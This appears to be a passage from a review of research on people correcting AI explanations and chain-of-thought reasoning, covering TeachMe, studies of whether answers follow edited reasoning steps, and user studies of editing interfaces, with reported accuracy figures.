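People also say they want to give feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants rated its importance at more than six out of seven in both experiments. These ratings do not show how much feedback they would give unprompted, because the researchers paid them to take part. About half of those who gave the weak classifier no feedback expected it to correct a mistake by itself, which would give them little reason to report one.

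### What a perfect simulated user leaves out

Even a careful person can do a lot of damage by correcting an explanation that is mostly sound. Suppose an explanation highlights ten words, one of which is a shortcut. A person who deletes the shortcut 90% of the time, and each good word 10% of the time, makes 0.9 correct and 0.9 wrong deletions on average, so half of the deletions remove good evidence. A simulated user would make one correct deletion and no wrong ones. The share of harmful corrections grows as the model loses shortcuts.

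Collecting several people's judgements helps if their mistakes are independent. But people judge words by meaning, so many will make the same mistakes, such as rejecting the word "problems" and keeping a shortcut that sounds relevant. In the FIND experiments, majorities of crowd workers kept features that mixed gender with abuse. Researchers usually make simulated users less perfect by corrupting their marks at random, which does not reproduce these shared mistakes.

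According to Wu and colleagues, a direct comparison by Shubhomoy Das and colleagues found that words labelled by real users improved a classifier less than words chosen with the help of the correct labels. Some algorithms did worse with the users' words than algorithms that ignored those words. A result from a perfect simulated user is therefore best read as an estimate of what a method can do with correct marks. People might contribute more than this, because a program that only strikes out words cannot suggest combining two features or using the sender's role, as the Enron students did.

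A simulated user can also imitate how people decide. Wu and colleagues wrote programs that selected words using strategies based on their experiments, and tested them on several datasets, with several learning algorithms and different amounts of training data. None of the strategies significantly improved accuracy on new texts.

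## Studies of people editing a language model's written reasoning

Before answering a question, a large language model can write out its reasoning as a series of steps, known as a chain of thought. A person who finds a mistake in one step can rewrite that step and have the model continue from the edited text. This lets the person specify what the model should have used instead, which they can't do by marking a highlighted word. Participants in a 2021 study by Huihan Yao and colleagues also put corrections into words, but a program turned those words into a training loss. Editing a chain of thought usually changes one answer and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model may repeat the mistake the next time someone asks.

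### Corrections that the system keeps

TeachMe, an earlier system from the Allen Institute for AI, did keep people's corrections. It extends a system that Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) introduced in *Entailer*, which makes the answer depend on the stated reasons by design but does not store corrections. Entailer turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "a magnet can attract a penny". A language model then writes premises that would support the statement, and scores how likely each premise is to be true and how likely the statement is to follow from them. For a statement *H* with premises *p<sub>i</sub>*, the score of a one-step proof is

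$$s(H) = s_e \prod_i s_d(p_i)$$

where *s<sub>d</sub>* is the score of a premise and *s<sub>e</sub>* the score of the inference. The system gives the answer with the highest-scoring proof. If two premises score 0.9 and 0.8 and the inference scores 0.95, the proof scores 0.68. If a correction lowers the second premise to 0.1, the proof drops to 0.09 and another answer can win.

Choosing answers this way did not reduce accuracy. On OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Entailer scored 75.2%, the same as when the model judged each answer directly. However, correcting premises would not fix every error. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the direct answer was right. A false premise caused the error in 33% of these cases and poor reasoning in 47%, while the remaining questions were faulty.

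*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, which adds user corrections and a memory to a question-answering model. In one example, TeachMe answers that a magnet can attract a penny, because a penny is made of copper and a magnet can attract copper. The user marks the second premise as false, and TeachMe stores the sentence "A magnet cannot attract copper". When someone later asks about a copper pan, TeachMe searches its memory for sentences that share words with the question, gives the model up to five of them as context, and also tries a proof that begins with each one.

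In the first test, a simulated user worked through 4,957 training questions from OBQA. Each time TeachMe gave a wrong answer, the program stored the key fact that the dataset lists for that question. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on 500 new questions, and from 73.6% to 75.9% on a second dataset. Without any written reasoning, the same model scored 75.2% and 74.1%, so the gain over direct answers was only 1.8 points on each dataset. Because the simulated user supplied the same fact whatever TeachMe's reasons were, the test shows that stored facts help but doesn't test feedback on explanations.

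Dalvi Mishra and colleagues then tested TeachMe with eight people from their own organisation. They picked 31 questions that depend on five facts and that TeachMe often got wrong. Each person corrected TeachMe on five of the questions, one for each fact, in an average of 19 minutes. Accuracy on the other 26 questions rose from 38% to 55%. Those questions depended on the same five facts, so this is evidence that corrections carry over to closely related questions.

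Participants marked one of TeachMe's statements as false in only 12% of their actions and supplied a fact missing from its reasoning in 61%. People shown only the wrong answer might have supplied many of the same facts, but the experiment did not include such a group.

Stored facts can also cause errors. After one user taught TeachMe that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate, it retrieved this fact for a question about which animal breathes with gills, and its answer changed from salmon to penguins. More often, TeachMe failed to retrieve a fact that would have helped, which accounted for 54% of the failures that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined after the simulated teaching.

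### Whether the answer follows an edited step

In Entailer, a fixed rule connects the reasons to the answer. An ordinary language model has no such rule, so its written steps may not be faithful to how it reached the answer. A person needs faithful steps to find the cause of a wrong answer. Editing the steps fixes the answer only if the model's next answer follows the edited text, which can happen even if the original steps were not faithful.

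In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) measured how often 12 open models change their answers to match edits to their reasoning. In each task, the model first fills in a structure that fully determines the answer. In one, it grades a chemistry answer by marking checklist items true or false and adding up the points for the true ones. If the researchers change a two-point item from true to false, the grade should fall by two. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the answer matched the structure. The averages are calculated from the published results for each model. The largest model is Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters.

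| Task | What the researchers edited | Average, before | Average, after | Largest model, before | Largest model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist items | 63 | 58 | 83 | 83 |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70 | 55 | 45 | 12 |
| Checking statements against a table | A query to the table | 29 | 48 | 66 | 77 |
| Predicting a program's output | A value in a step-by-step trace | 46 | 30 | 74 | 17 |

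The largest model followed the edited checklist well, because it needed the checklist to work out the grade. It mostly ignored edits to the program trace, probably because it could work out the output from the program itself. A more capable model may therefore be harder to correct through its written steps when it can work out the answer without them.

A model is sometimes right to ignore an edit, as when someone writes a false value into a trace and the model still gives the program's true output. Ignoring a correction is worse, and Somov and colleagues found that models generally followed corrections less often than edits that introduced errors. But they tested corrections only on examples where the model's structure had been wrong, and introduced errors only where it had been right. The corrected examples were probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

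The most effective remedy was to have the model pass the edited structure to a program that calculates the answer. In most cases this cut the loss of consistency after editing to less than three percentage points. Instructing the model to prioritize the edited structure was less reliable. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest such instruction raised the share of examples that were consistent both before and after editing from 52% to 63% in grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% in checking claims.

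These rates come from checklists, queries and traces, and Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode. Free-form reasoning is harder to test because no formula determines which answer should follow from an edited sentence. Researchers have usually altered the text and checked whether the answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) argues that this method overstates faithfulness. The model may only be rereading a text that the edit has made inconsistent, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the original answer depended on the content of the original step.

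The paper's stricter test replaces each step with a version that points to a different entity, and checks whether the answer changes to the one the new version implies. The more capable of the two models did better. The weaker model's reasoning became less connected to its answers as the tasks got harder. A model that rereads the text helps someone editing a step, because the edit can then take effect. But the person may have spent time looking for the cause of an error in steps that did not cause it.

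### Ratings and results from real participants

People also have to notice the mistake. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether they do with 80 online participants. Each checked Llama 3.3's solutions to four school mathematics problems, two of them correct and two incorrect. Participants who judged an answer wrong wrote feedback on the faulty step, and the model redid the solution from that point.

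One group of 37 people saw reasoning divided into self-contained steps, with labelled premises and links between steps that depend on each other. The other group, of 43, saw an ordinary chain of thought.

| Measure | Structured steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 36% | 60% |

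People rated the structured version as more useful, and the difference was statistically significant, but they were not significantly better at finding or fixing mistakes with it. It was also about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out its benefits.

The last row includes only 13 people from the first group and 24 from the second, because the others never recognised a mistake. More than half of the participants therefore missed every wrong answer they saw, even though the problems were school mathematics and they were offered a bonus for good performance. Llama 3.3 solves about 95% of these problems, so in ordinary use people would see far fewer mistakes and might check less carefully.

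*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, an interface that displays the reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1 as a tree of topics. Users can add, change or delete parts of the tree, and Hippo sometimes pauses to prompt them for missing information. The model then writes its response from the edited reasoning. Sixteen participants used both Hippo and a plain-text version in which they could also edit the reasoning. They asked about personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. These questions had no correct answers, and the study collected only ratings and comments.

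On a seven-point scale, the average rating for control rose from 4.19 with plain text to 5.75 with Hippo, and awareness of the model's assumptions rose from 4.69 to 6.25. Satisfaction with the response rose from 5.50 to 6.06, but this increase was not significant. Because both versions allowed editing, the gains must come from other features of Hippo, such as the tree or the questions. Participants rarely changed the reasoning unless Hippo asked them something, and one said of the plain-text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start."

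Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025) present *Vis-CoT*, which draws each step of the model's reasoning as a point in a graph. Users can flag a step, remove it along with everything that follows from it, or add a new one. In one example, the model correctly counts 98 legs on a farmer's cows and chickens, then adds two for the farmer. The user removes that last step, which leaves the right answer. They report that with Llama 2, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on school mathematics, from 79.5% to 94.1% on yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and from 68% to 92% on planning tasks. Average trust was 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a version in which users could only accept an answer or have the model start again.

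These results warrant caution. Pather and colleagues report no significance tests and do not make clear who corrected the full test sets. They recruited 24 participants for the user study, but at the participants' average of 285 seconds per task, one pass through the 1,319 mathematics problems would take more than 100 hours. The accuracy figures also combine the person's knowledge with the model's, because someone who can solve a school mathematics problem can type in the missing step. The study had no comparison group that worked without the model.

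### Editing a step or describing the mistake

The largest experiment on editing, *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used mostly simulated corrections. It compared two ways of passing a correction to a model. In the dialogue version, a follow-up message describes the model's mistake. In the editing version, the correction goes straight into the reasoning. A program then highlights the edited part, shortens what comes before it, removes most of what comes after it and hides numbers outside it. A second language model condenses the result into a hint, and the main model starts again from the question and the hint.

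Zhou and colleagues tested this on thousands of problems by replacing the person with a language model that compares each answer with a reference solution and writes the feedback. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Problems | First answer | Dialogue, one round | Editing, one round | Dialogue, four rounds | Editing, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 89.1 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
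| STEM20K | 54.2 | 65.2 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
| Gaokao-MM | 68.0 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 93.4 |

On STEM20K, a set of difficult science and mathematics problems, one round of editing repaired 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% for one round of dialogue. After four rounds, the figures were 71% and 57%. The person's edit is only part of the method; when Zhou and colleagues left out the program's text processing, the rate of successful corrections fell by 23%.

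They also had university students correct 200 of the hardest problems. After four rounds, the model had solved 172 of these with the students' corrections and 150 with the simulated ones. This suggests that the simulation did not exaggerate what capable students can do. The result is less informative about people like Schröppel's participants, many of whom never found a mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on users recognising faulty reasoning, and that the model may follow a wrong correction just as readily as a right one.

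The corrected reasoning also helped the model answer later questions. When Zhou and colleagues asked the same question again and included the corrected reasoning, the model was right 92% of the time, compared with 61% when they included the full dialogue instead. When they changed the values in the question, it was right 59% of the time with the corrected reasoning and 27% with the dialogue. As in TeachMe, this works only if the system stores the correction and supplies it again.

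### Telling the model only that its answer is wrong

In both dialogue and editing, people tell the model what was wrong with its reasoning. None of the studies of people's corrections described here compares this with telling the model only that its answer is wrong and letting it try again, so they can't show how much the extra information helps.

A bare "wrong" can be worth a lot. For a yes/no question like those in the Vis-CoT experiment, it gives away the right answer. On harder questions, the model gets another attempt. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem each time it retries. After four retries, its chance of having solved it at least once is

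$$1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$$

The dialogue version in Deep Interaction repaired 57% of the wrong answers on STEM20K in four rounds. A model with this hypothetical retry rate would have done as well without any feedback on its reasoning.

Another result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that retries account for much of the gain. They compared their editing method with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without outside help. Both started at 81.6%. By the fifth round, Self-Refine had reached 90.6% and editing 96.8%, so Self-Refine's gain was about three fifths as large.

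Some evidence suggests that telling a model which step is faulty helps. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models generally struggled to find mistakes in reasoning but could correct them when given their location. Current models may be better at finding their own mistakes, which would make human help in locating them less valuable.

Detailed feedback also has limits. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested models that received feedback over several rounds from a model with access to the correct answers. Their accuracy levelled off below what full use of the feedback should have produced. The paper attributes most of the remaining errors to the models' resistance to feedback rather than to poor feedback.

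A direct test could give the same model the same number of retries under three conditions: a message that the answer is wrong, a message that also identifies the faulty step, and a corrected version of that step. Open-ended questions would keep the first message from revealing the answer. If people supplied the feedback, the test should also record the mistakes they miss and the time they take, because judging an answer wrong may be much quicker than finding and rewriting the faulty step.
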